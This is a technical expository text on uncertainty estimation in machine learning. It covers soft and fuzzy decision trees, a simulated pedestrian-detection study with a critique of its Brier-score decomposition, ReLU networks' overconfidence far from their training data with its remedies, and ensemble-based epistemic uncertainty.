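*Learning Representations for Axis-Aligned Decision Forests through Input Perturbation* (2020) analyses this kind of averaging, in which the standard deviation controls how far the smoothing reaches. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the estimate changes noticeably only for readings very close to 15 m. With 5 m, even a pedestrian at 10 m would get an estimate of 0.074 instead of 0.05, and much of the difference between the leaves would be lost.

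The calculation suits a tree that was trained on exact distances, such as those from a simulator, and is then used with a noisy sensor. If the calibration data came from the same noisy sensor, the leaf frequencies already reflect its errors, and averaging again would count them twice.

Other methods allow for inexact inputs while building the tree. *Uncertain Trees* (2018) treats the measured input as an inexact reading of an unknown true input, so a training case can belong to more than one region. *Ensembles of Probabilistic Regression Trees* (2024) gives each input variable its own noise width. As all the widths shrink to zero, its trees become ordinary regression trees.

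The threshold is uncertain too. A different training sample might have put it at 14.7 m or 15.2 m, and averaging over these possible thresholds also turns the jump into a slope. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) works out how such a threshold varies from sample to sample, and shows that a suitable smoothing function can imitate the effect of drawing new training samples. Smoothing can therefore make sense even if the distance measurements are perfect.

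### Forests, fuzzy trees and soft trees

A random forest averages trees trained on different samples, so it already contains some of this variation. Suppose 100 trees have the same leaf values, 0.05 and 0.20, but their thresholds are spread evenly between 13 m and 17 m. Five of the thresholds lie between 14.9 m and 15.1 m, so the forest's estimate rises by only 5/100 × 0.15 = 0.0075 between those distances. The forest still has hard boundaries, but its estimate changes in many small jumps instead of one large one. If most trees have nearly the same threshold, a large jump remains.

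Nielsen describes a 2002 alternative by Margineantu and Dietterich that builds a branch for each new case, partly according to that case's own features. Its estimate is more specific to the case than a large leaf's. The method gave more accurate probabilities than averaging ordinary trees, but it ranked the cases less well and requires more computation for every prediction.

**Fuzzy trees** let a case belong to several branches at once. Gerber and colleagues adapted a method by Marcelloni, Matteis and Segatori (2015), which works as follows for a numerical factor such as distance:

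1. Each split has three reference values: the lowest value of the factor, the highest, and one in between that the training algorithm chooses.
2. Each reference value has a branch. A case exactly at a reference value belongs entirely to that branch. Between two reference values, its membership shifts from one branch to the other in a straight line.
3. The memberships along the path to a leaf, multiplied together, give the leaf's weight.
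4. The estimate is the weighted sum of all the leaf values.

In an example from the slides, the reference distances are 2.37 m, 15.14 m and 24.42 m. A pedestrian at 8.76 m is halfway between the two lower values and has memberships of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Further splits divide these weights until three leaves have weights above zero:

0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27

The algorithm chooses the middle value by looking for the split that best separates right from wrong outputs, as in an ordinary tree, but a training case can count partly in one branch and partly in another. Categorical factors, such as the type of pedestrian, still have yes-or-no splits. Gerber and colleagues recommend treating a factor as categorical if a jump in the uncertainty is realistic, so that the method does not smooth the jump away.

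**Soft trees**, which Irsoy, Yildiz and Alpaydin introduced in 2012, replace each yes-or-no question with a sigmoid. For a split on distance, the weight of the farther branch is

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(x − t))),

where t is the threshold and w the steepness. Products of these weights again determine how much each leaf contributes. With t = 15 m, the steepness has the following effect on the example:

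| Steepness w (per metre) | Estimate at 14.9 m | Estimate at 15.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 3.4 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.182 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.200 |

A steepness of 3.4 almost reproduces the averaging over a 0.5 m measurement error, while a steepness of 200 makes the tree practically hard again. The steepness is learned in small steps by gradient descent, as in neural networks, so it need not match the precision of any sensor. In the original design, every split uses a weighted sum of all the features. Gerber and colleagues allowed only one feature per split to keep the tree readable.

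### The cost in run time and readability

A hard tree of depth 8 evaluates eight splits to reach a leaf. In a soft tree of the same depth, all 255 splits and 256 leaves contribute to every estimate. In a fuzzy tree of that depth, a case can belong partly to two of the three branches at each split, so up to 256 leaves can contribute. Each additional level doubles the number of leaves that can contribute in a soft or fuzzy tree. A forest of 100 hard trees of depth 8 takes much less computation than 100 soft trees of the same depth, because it evaluates 800 splits per estimate instead of combining 25,600 leaves.

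The difference may be smaller in practice, because a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard one, as *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) notes. It also mentions a shortcut by Frosst and Hinton (2017), who follow only the most probable path. This restores speed but should also bring back the jump, because the most probable leaf changes abruptly where two branches have equal weight.

Another shortcut is to pick each branch at random according to its weight. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a low-power chip for predicting low blood sugar that does this. In the distance example, a single random path at 14.9 m would give 0.05 in 58% of runs and 0.20 in the other 42%. Only the average over many runs is smooth, so how much this shortcut saves depends on how many runs are needed.

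Smoothing also makes the estimate harder to explain. An engineer can explain a hard tree's estimate by tracing a single path, but explaining a soft tree's estimate involves a weighted sum over every leaf. Gerber and colleagues consider this feasible for fuzzy trees of height 5 to 8, though clearly more work. An ensemble multiplies that work by the number of trees.

### The pedestrian study

Gerber and colleagues tested whether smoothing improves the wrapper's estimates. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record images of pedestrians crossing the road up to 25 m ahead of a car. For each image, they recorded factors that a wrapper could use, including distance, how much of the pedestrian was hidden, sun position, rain and fog. The training images covered all kinds of weather evenly. For calibration and evaluation, they sampled the weather from ten years of German observations.

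The researchers tested YOLOv3, a neural network that draws boxes around objects. It had learned to recognise people from ordinary photographs, and they did not train it further. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least a quarter of the area the two boxes cover together.

This gave 1,204,119 data points for training, 402,040 for calibration and 400,884 for evaluation. Images from one simulated sequence resemble each other, so the researchers kept each sequence entirely in either the calibration or the evaluation set. They tried several settings for each type of tree and reported the version with the best Brier score.

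The table gives their results and the reduction in Brier score compared with a constant forecast. Always forecasting the overall error rate r gives a Brier score equal to the variance, r(1 − r). This variance is 0.20284 for all six methods, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. Unspecificity is the variance minus the resolution, so lower is better in every column except the reduction.

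| Method | Brier score | Reduction | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.12176 | 40.0% | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.11908 | 41.3% | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.13568 | 33.1% | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.13799 | 32.0% | 0.00407 | 0.13393 | 0.08611 |
| Soft tree | 0.16239 | 19.9% | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |
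| Bagged soft trees | 0.16279 | 19.7% | 0.00001 | 0.16277 | 0.10751 |

Only the forest had a better Brier score than the plain tree, and only by 0.0027. This is weak evidence for forests, because the study gives no margin of error and images within a sequence are similar, which makes the 400,884 points less informative than the same number of independent points. The forest also smoothed the estimates least. The fuzzy and soft methods produced the gentlest transitions, but their Brier scores were clearly worse.

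Those scores may be due to the particular versions of fuzzy and soft trees that the study tested, rather than to smoothing itself. The fuzzy tree in the slides shifts from one branch to the next over almost 13 m, far more than a plausible measurement error, and such a wide transition can blur real differences between distances. A narrower one might have done better. Restricting each split to one feature may also have weakened the soft trees, which normally combine all the features.

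The calibration step is another possible cause. The researchers calibrated all the models at a confidence level of 99.99%. In a plain tree, this gives each leaf an upper bound calculated from whole-number counts of right and wrong outputs. A soft tree spreads each case over all its leaves, so its counts are fractional, and the researchers do not explain in the paper how they calculated bounds from these.

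### Does smoothing really harm reliability?

Gerber and colleagues interpret the other columns as showing a trade-off in which smoothing improves resolution but makes the estimates less reliable and biases them towards overconfidence. The soft tree's figures cast doubt on this. Its unspecificity of 0.00001 means that its resolution is almost perfect. If that resolution were real, anyone could relabel the soft tree's outputs with the observed error rates and predict nearly every mistake of the detector from factors such as distance and weather. Yet the soft tree had one of the worst Brier scores in the study.

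A different explanation is that nearly all of the soft tree's estimates were unique. The Brier split compares each estimate s with the error rate c among cases that received the same estimate. If a case is the only one with its estimate, c is simply its own outcome y, either 0 or 1. It follows that

unreliability = mean of (s − y)² = Brier score, and resolution = mean of (y − r)² = r(1 − r) = variance.

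The unspecificity is then zero and the unreliability equals the Brier score, no matter how good the estimates are. Both rows for soft trees show this pattern.

Even perfect calibration does not prevent this. Suppose, for example, that a detector is wrong in three of ten cases and the wrapper gives each case an uncertainty of 0.3. Suppose the ten estimates then change by tiny, different amounts, to 0.3001, 0.3002 and so on.

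| Estimates | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All slightly different | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.147 |

For practical purposes the estimates are the same, but the split now shows perfect resolution and terrible reliability.

The overconfidence column, which counts only estimates below the observed error rate, has the same weakness. When every case forms its own group, the observed rate for a wrong output is 1, so any estimate below 1 counts as overconfident. For a correct output the rate is 0, and any estimate above 0 counts as underconfident. Among cases with a true error rate of q and a correct estimate of q, overconfidence makes up a share of

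q(1 − q)² / [q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q²] = 1 − q

of the unreliability. It is 70% in the example. Whenever errors are rarer than correct outputs, perfectly calibrated estimates therefore appear biased towards overconfidence. In the pedestrian study, the share ranges from 53% for the forest to 66% for the bagged soft trees, which is no higher than calibrated estimates could produce.

Whether this explains the table depends on how the researchers grouped the estimates. They cite Murphy's 1973 paper for the split but do not say whether they grouped by exact value or by bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe prove in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that grouping by bins adds two terms to the usual three components, to account for the variation within each bin. In their example of 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, the three components together exceeded the true Brier score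 by up to 25% when there were few bins. In the pedestrian study, unspecificity and unreliability add up to the Brier score in every row, to within 0.00001. This suggests that the researchers grouped by exact value or by extremely narrow bins, unless they calculated one component by subtracting the other from the Brier score.

The other smoothed methods fit this explanation too. A plain tree has only as many different estimates as leaves, so each group can hold thousands of cases. Forests and fuzzy trees have many more different estimates, but some cases still share one, for example because they fall in the same leaf of every tree. Their unspecificity is therefore small but not zero. This is an inference from the published numbers, and it means that the unreliability and overconfidence columns can't be used to tell whether the smoothed estimates were well calibrated. The total Brier score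 doesn't depend on grouping, so the fuzzy and soft trees' poor results on it are still valid.

The expected calibration error has the same problem if each of its groups consists of identical forecasts. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) describes a long series of forecasts of 1/2. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount puts it in its own bin, and the measured error becomes large. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with only two kinds of input, one always negative and the other always positive. Forecasting 1/2 for both gives an error of zero, but forecasting 0.499 for the negative kind and 0.501 for the positive kind gives an error of 0.499. According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), such a jump can occur only where a model gives the same probability to at least two different inputs.

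One remedy is to measure how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the two-input example, that distance is at most 0.001, because moving both forecasts to 1/2 is enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the distance never changes by more than the average change in the forecasts, and gives a way to estimate it from data using equal-width bins.

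A simpler check would also help the pedestrian study. The researchers could sort each method's estimates into ten equal groups of about 40,000 evaluation points and compare the average estimate in each group with its error rate. In 2023, Groß and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the pedestrian study, plotted this comparison for their traffic-sign wrappers, which used a plain decision tree with a maximum depth of 8.

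### Smoothing some boundaries and keeping others

A later Bayesian tree model, *SBAMDT* (2025), learns whether each split should be hard or soft. This suits a wrapper in which uncertainty rises gradually with distance but jumps when the headlights fail. Soft BART (Linero and Yang, 2018) makes every split soft and sets one level of smoothness for each tree.

*Soft Hoeffding Tree* (2024), designed for data that arrive continuously, mixes both kinds of rule within each split. The weight of the left branch is

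α × S + (1 − α) × I,

where S is a smooth function of all the features and I is 1 or 0 according to a simple threshold. A small α makes the tree easier to read because the threshold then dominates. It also leaves most of the jump in place. With leaf values of 0.05 and 0.20 and α = 0.2, the estimate still jumps by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 at the threshold, so this compromise would do little for the pedestrian at 15 m.

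Histogram binning could restore a guarantee after smoothing. It sorts held-out cases by the model's score, divides them into groups of equal size and replaces the scores in each group with the observed frequency. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) proves calibration guarantees for this method. The pedestrian study's 402,040 calibration points would give 20 groups of about 20,000 points each. Binning a soft tree's scores would bring back hard boundaries, but they would separate cases with similar scores. The jumps should therefore be smaller than between two leaves of a plain tree, where neighbouring cases can have estimates of 16% and 43%.

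## Why can both kinds of model be confident far from their training data?

Smoothing changes a tree's estimates only near its thresholds. Suppose a tree is trained on cases with x between −1 and 1. Its last threshold is at x = 0.5, and 90% of the training cases above it are positive. The tree gives new cases at x = 1 and x = 1,000 the same 0.9 probability of being positive, because no threshold separates them.

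A neural network trained on the same data can be far more confident. If its logit is 2x at the edge of the data, the probability of the positive class, 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), is 0.88 at x = 1. If the logit is still 2x at x = 10, the probability there is 0.999999998, although the training data contain no similar cases.

### Regions that extend without limit

The straight line comes from the network's ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With one input feature, a unit in the first layer switches on or off at a single point. The network's logit is a straight line between neighbouring switching points. There are only finitely many of these points, so beyond the last one the logit follows the same straight line forever.

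With several features, the switching points become boundaries that cut the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. A decision tree also divides the space into polytopes, specifically boxes. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) uses this shared structure to treat forests and ReLU networks alike. In both kinds of model, a finite number of regions covers the whole space, so the outermost regions must extend without limit. A tree keeps a constant estimate in each region, while a ReLU network applies a linear function.

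As a case moves away from the training data in a straight line, it eventually stays in the same leaf of every tree, so a forest's average and a boosted model's total score also stop changing. If all these leaves contain only positive training cases, the forest gives a probability of 1, however far away the case is.

The same limit appears in regression. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables built from school maths problems, including questions whose answers lay outside the training range. Tree ensembles cannot predict a value above the training maximum, and they answered at most 0.2% of these questions correctly. TabPFN-2.5, a transformer for tables, followed the trend beyond the training range, but only 7.8% of its answers were correct. Because of this limit in trees, Kanazawa (2025), in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, considers them poorly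 suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty and recommends his own tree-based method mainly for aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why a network's confidence approaches 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network approaches 1 in almost every direction. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. In each region, the logits of such a network are

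f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of slopes for each class. The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows in V. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k with

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have no volume, like a line in a plane. The proof has three steps:

1. The points αx form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.
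2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The rows all differ, so for almost every x one class has a larger slope vₖ·x than all the others. Call it class m.
3. The confidence in class m is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₘ)·x + aⱼ − aₘ)), summed over the other classes. Every (vⱼ − vₘ)·x is negative, so the exponentials shrink towards zero as α grows.

The assumption fails, for example, if every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero in an outer region. All slopes are then zero, and the confidence stays constant, as in a tree. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network.

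Many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, which the theorem does not cover. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows almost linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other. A likely reason is that some units in the network grow in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

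### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Temperature scaling with T = 10 turns the logit 2x into 0.2x, so the probability at x = 10 falls to 0.88. At x = 100, however, it is again practically 1, because scaling only moves the overconfidence ten times farther out. Scaling also lowers the probability at x = 1 from 0.88 to 0.55, although nearby training data support a higher estimate.

Hein and colleagues point out that refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't filter out those far from the training data, because the network can be highly confident about them. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

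### What does "far away" mean for images?

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so the enlarged noise images are not valid. This limit also means that no valid image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Networks can still be overconfident on valid images. When the researchers brought the enlarged noise back into the valid range, each ordinarily trained network was more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

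Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel can turn every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance between the two pictures is then the largest possible, yet a person would hardly notice the change. But a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 while most pixels stay the same.

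Methods for images therefore usually measure distance between features, the numbers that an earlier part of the network (the encoder) computes from the image, so the result depends on the encoder. If the encoder computes nearly the same features for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one, the distance between them will be small.

### Earlier remedies: sample outliers and a Bayesian last layer

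One remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in the training data. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and added a loss term that penalises high confidence on them. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and penalises the confidence there. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "worst-case noise" was found by this kind of search.

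| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Test error on familiar images hardly changed. Confidence fell to the minimum of 0.1 on noise and fell sharply on house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The method's success therefore depends on which outliers the developers choose. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure at about the same time, which uses large collections of real images instead of noise. Others add unrelated data to the calibration set, which leaves the network unchanged.

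The theorem still holds for networks trained on outliers, because they still consist of ReLU units. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but the factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, do limit the confidence far away. They replace each fixed weight in the last layer with a bell curve of plausible weights and average the predictions over them. With one feature x and a weight with mean m and standard deviation s, the averaged probability is approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where

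z = mx / √(1 + (π/8)s²x²).

For large x, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to x, so z approaches m / (s√(π/8)) instead of growing without limit. With m = 2, the probabilities are as follows:

| x | Fixed weight | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

This guarantees only that the confidence stays below 1, and 0.96 may still be far too high. A larger s lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence near the training data, where 0.88 may have been right. More training data usually determine the weights more precisely, which makes s smaller and moves the limit closer to 1.

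The method takes little computation, because developers can calculate the spread of the weights after training, from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. It also leaves the predicted class unchanged, since z is zero exactly where the original logit is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the limit only for two classes, though their experiments with more classes also gave good results.

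### Kernels and distance-aware networks

Another approach makes the estimate depend directly on distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues already showed in 2018 that this works for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bell curves centred on the training points. Far from all these points, every logit approaches zero and the classes get equal probabilities. Let K be the number of classes, γ the narrowness of the curves and A the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

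r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough.

Dey and colleagues bring this property to ordinary forests and ReLU networks. Their current method, which they published as *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the regions of the trained model but replaces the function inside them:

1. Find the regions that contain training cases.
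2. Fit a Gaussian kernel (a bell curve in one or more dimensions) to each region. Cases from similar regions also count, with lower weights. In a forest, two cases are similar if they share a leaf in many trees. In a network, they are similar if they switch on many of the same units.
3. For a new case, use the kernel of the nearest region to estimate how densely each class occurs there.
4. Add a small constant to every class's density and combine the densities with the base rates by Bayes' rule.

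The constant is what brings the estimates back to the base rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training cases are positive, and the outermost region holds 90 positives and 10 negatives. If g is the height of the kernel at the new case and δ the constant, the probability of the positive class is

[0.3 × (90/300 × g + δ)] / [0.3 × (90/300 × g + δ) + 0.7 × (10/700 × g + δ)] = (0.09g + 0.3δ) / (0.1g + δ).

Without δ, the kernel cancels and the result is always 0.9, as in a tree. With a one-dimensional kernel and δ = 0.000001, it changes with distance:

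| Distance from the kernel's centre, in standard deviations | Plain tree | Kernel plus constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Dey and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the base rates as distance from the training data grows, provided the kernels' widths are neither zero nor unlimited. The proof does not determine how close to the data this happens, so they ran experiments. On 45 tabular data sets, the method generally preserved or improved accuracy and brought estimates far from the data much closer to the base rates. Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not help far from the data. They excluded data sets with categorical features or missing values.

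For images, they applied the method to the last two layers of a vision transformer. The next table gives the average gap between the network's confidence on unfamiliar images and the largest base rate, which was 0.1 for both training sets.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Uncorrected | ACET | Outlier exposure | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
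| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

ACET worked well on noise, which it trains on, but made the network more confident on other unfamiliar images. This contradicts its 2018 results on house numbers. Dey and colleagues explain that such methods depend strongly on the network and on the outliers used in training. Their comparison favours their own method, because methods score better on their measure when confidence returns to base rates. When they measured only how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, outlier exposure did better in some cases, such as a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers.

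The kernel method lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.1% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.7% to 85.5% on CIFAR-100. Fitting it took a few minutes on a laptop, while ACET took about two days on GPUs. However, the kernel method compares every pair of training cases, so its computation grows with the square of the number of cases. The researchers did not test it on very large data sets such as the full ImageNet.

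Distance-aware networks are trained to make their uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. Dey and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues (2023), which learns features and fits a Gaussian process to them. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training points. But developers have to train the network in a particular way, so they cannot simply correct an existing one.

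Another type estimates how densely the training cases lie around the new case's features and uses this density as evidence, much like a count of similar cases. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to changes, uses an earlier theorem about such networks. The theorem assumes a ReLU encoder whose rows of slopes are linearly independent in each region, and a density with bounded derivatives. Under these assumptions, for almost every input x, the features of the scaled input αx move away in a straight line as α grows, and the evidence approaches zero. The same linear growth makes ordinary ReLU networks overconfident, but here it helps identify unfamiliar cases.

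*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a regression tree and uses it to extrapolate when an input lies outside the leaf's training data. This lets the tree make predictions beyond the training range and give wider uncertainty, and it improved extrapolation substantially in the paper's tests.

### Is the base rate the right answer?

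Returning to the base rate makes sense if the new case belongs to one of the known classes, its features provide no usable information, and the classes are as common among such cases as in the training data. Checking these conditions far from the training data requires collecting labels there.

Sometimes the trend in the data is a better guide than the overall error rate. The tree for the pedestrian detector assigns an error rate of 5% up to 15 m and 20% beyond. If half the training cases lie in each leaf, the overall error rate is 12.5%. At 60 m, the detector probably misses more than 20% of pedestrians, so the tree's estimate of 20% would be too low, and returning to 12.5% would make it worse. The uncertainty wrapper's scope model is more cautious, since it treats every output outside the intended scope as wrong.

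A model that returns to the base rate can also look confident. If 1% of patients have a disease, such a model gives a photograph of a brick wall a 99% probability of "healthy". A doctor who reviews only low-confidence cases would never see the photograph, yet the measure Dey and colleagues use would record no error. If the model instead gave both classes equal probabilities, the doctor would see the photograph, but the model would greatly exaggerate the risk for a genuine patient with unusual features. It is therefore safer to report the distance or the evidence separately from the class probability.

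Sometimes, however, the training data can determine the answer even for a distant input. Rocha and colleagues tested models on an artificial wave pattern defined by an exact formula. A model that had recovered the formula could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data. Distance-based measures rated these questions as the most uncertain, while ensembles, whose disagreement is meant to reveal unfamiliar inputs, gave confident wrong answers. No such formula is known for X-rays or loan applications, so a large distance is still a good reason to have a person look at the case.

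## Does disagreement between models show what they do not know?

Disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well is a sign that a case is unfamiliar, as is distance from the training data. If ten networks all predict a 50% chance of disease from a patient's X-ray, the X-ray is probably ambiguous. If five predict 95% and the other five predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine the answer.

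Such a group of models is an ensemble, and the individual models are its members. The ensemble predicts the average of its members' probabilities, and the spread around that average serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The spread is small when all the members make the same mistake, so how well it measures this uncertainty depends on what makes the members differ.

### Where the differences come from

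A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, usually with the same architecture and training data. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights and is typically trained on the data in a different random order. Near the training cases, the loss pushes all the networks towards similar outputs. Elsewhere it has little influence, so differences caused by the random start can remain. Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, both in training and in use. Dropout takes less computation because it trains only one network. It switches off random units at prediction time and treats each run as a member of the ensemble.

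A random forest is already an ensemble, and its trees differ through the random choice of cases and features.

The trees of a boosted model can't serve as ensemble members, because each tree only corrects the sum of the earlier ones and makes no forecast of its own. An ensemble instead requires several complete boosted models, trained with some randomness. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses ten LightGBM models, with every tree trained on a random half of the data.

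In 2021 Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko proposed the virtual ensemble, a way to get an ensemble from a single boosted model. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so the partial sum is a usable forecast at any point after the first few hundred trees. In a model with 1,000 trees, the sums after 550, 600 and so on up to 1,000 trees could serve as ten members. The method adds random noise to the boosting steps so that the members differ more, and it takes no more training than one model. But all ten members share their first 550 trees, so we would expect them to disagree less than separately trained models.

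### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to turn disagreement into a number, which Depeweg and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, here measured in bits (with base-2 logarithms). For two classes it is 1 bit at 50-50, 0.47 bits at 90-10 and zero if one class is certain. With M members and their forecasts p₁ to p_M, the split is

- total uncertainty = H(average of p₁, …, p_M)
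- aleatoric part = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric part.

The epistemic part, also called mutual information, is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. It is the average number of bits by which our uncertainty about the outcome would fall if one of the members were right and we learned which one.

| Members' probabilities for the positive class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
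|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average forecast is 0.5 in every row.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic entropy depends on the ensemble's members as well as on the data. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 throughout some region, and there are thousands of training cases there to estimate it from. In a forest of fully grown trees, every leaf is pure, so about 70 of 100 trees give a probability of 1 and the other 30 give 0. The total entropy is 0.88 bits, all of it classed as epistemic. If the leaves hold hundreds of cases instead, every tree gives about 0.7, and the same 0.88 bits are classed almost entirely as aleatoric. The data and the average forecast are the same in both forests, so anyone who applies the entropy split to a forest should first check how large the leaves are.

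Hofman and colleagues derive a split of this kind from any proper scoring rule, and log loss gives the entropy version. With zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, the epistemic part is above zero only when members disagree about the most probable class. If three members put the probability of one class at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the epistemic part is zero in the zero-one version and 0.06 bits in the entropy version. In their experiments, the entropy version was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the zero-one version was best for active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which cases people label next.

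Entropy also ignores any order among the classes. A forecast split evenly between "poor" and "fair" has the same entropy as one split evenly between "poor" and "good". Haas and Hüllermeier ask a yes-or-no question at each step of the scale (is the grade above "poor"? is it above "fair"?) and add up the uncertainties of the answers. With p(1 − p) as the uncertainty of each answer, the first forecast scores 0.25 and the second 0.50. This measure was significantly better at finding likely errors when both the number and the size of the errors counted, but entropy-based measures did better for unfamiliar inputs.

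### Networks and boosted trees on unfamiliar inputs

Haas and Hüllermeier ran the test for unfamiliar inputs on 23 data sets with ordered classes, such as wines graded by quality. They mixed the held-out cases of each data set with an equal number of foreign cases. The numerical features of the foreign cases came from Year MSD, a data set about songs, and the categorical features were random. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foreign case gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect detection scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that the foreign cases tend to get the lower uncertainty.

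The table gives some of the scores for the entropy split, along with the averages over all 23 data sets.

| Data set | Trees, aleatoric | Trees, epistemic | Networks, aleatoric | Networks, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Wine | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| LEV | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| New Thyroid | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| TAE | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
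| Average of 23 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

With neural networks, the epistemic part scored higher than both the aleatoric part and the total on all 23 data sets. With boosted trees, it did so on only 16. The aleatoric part scored highest on four of the others and the total on three.

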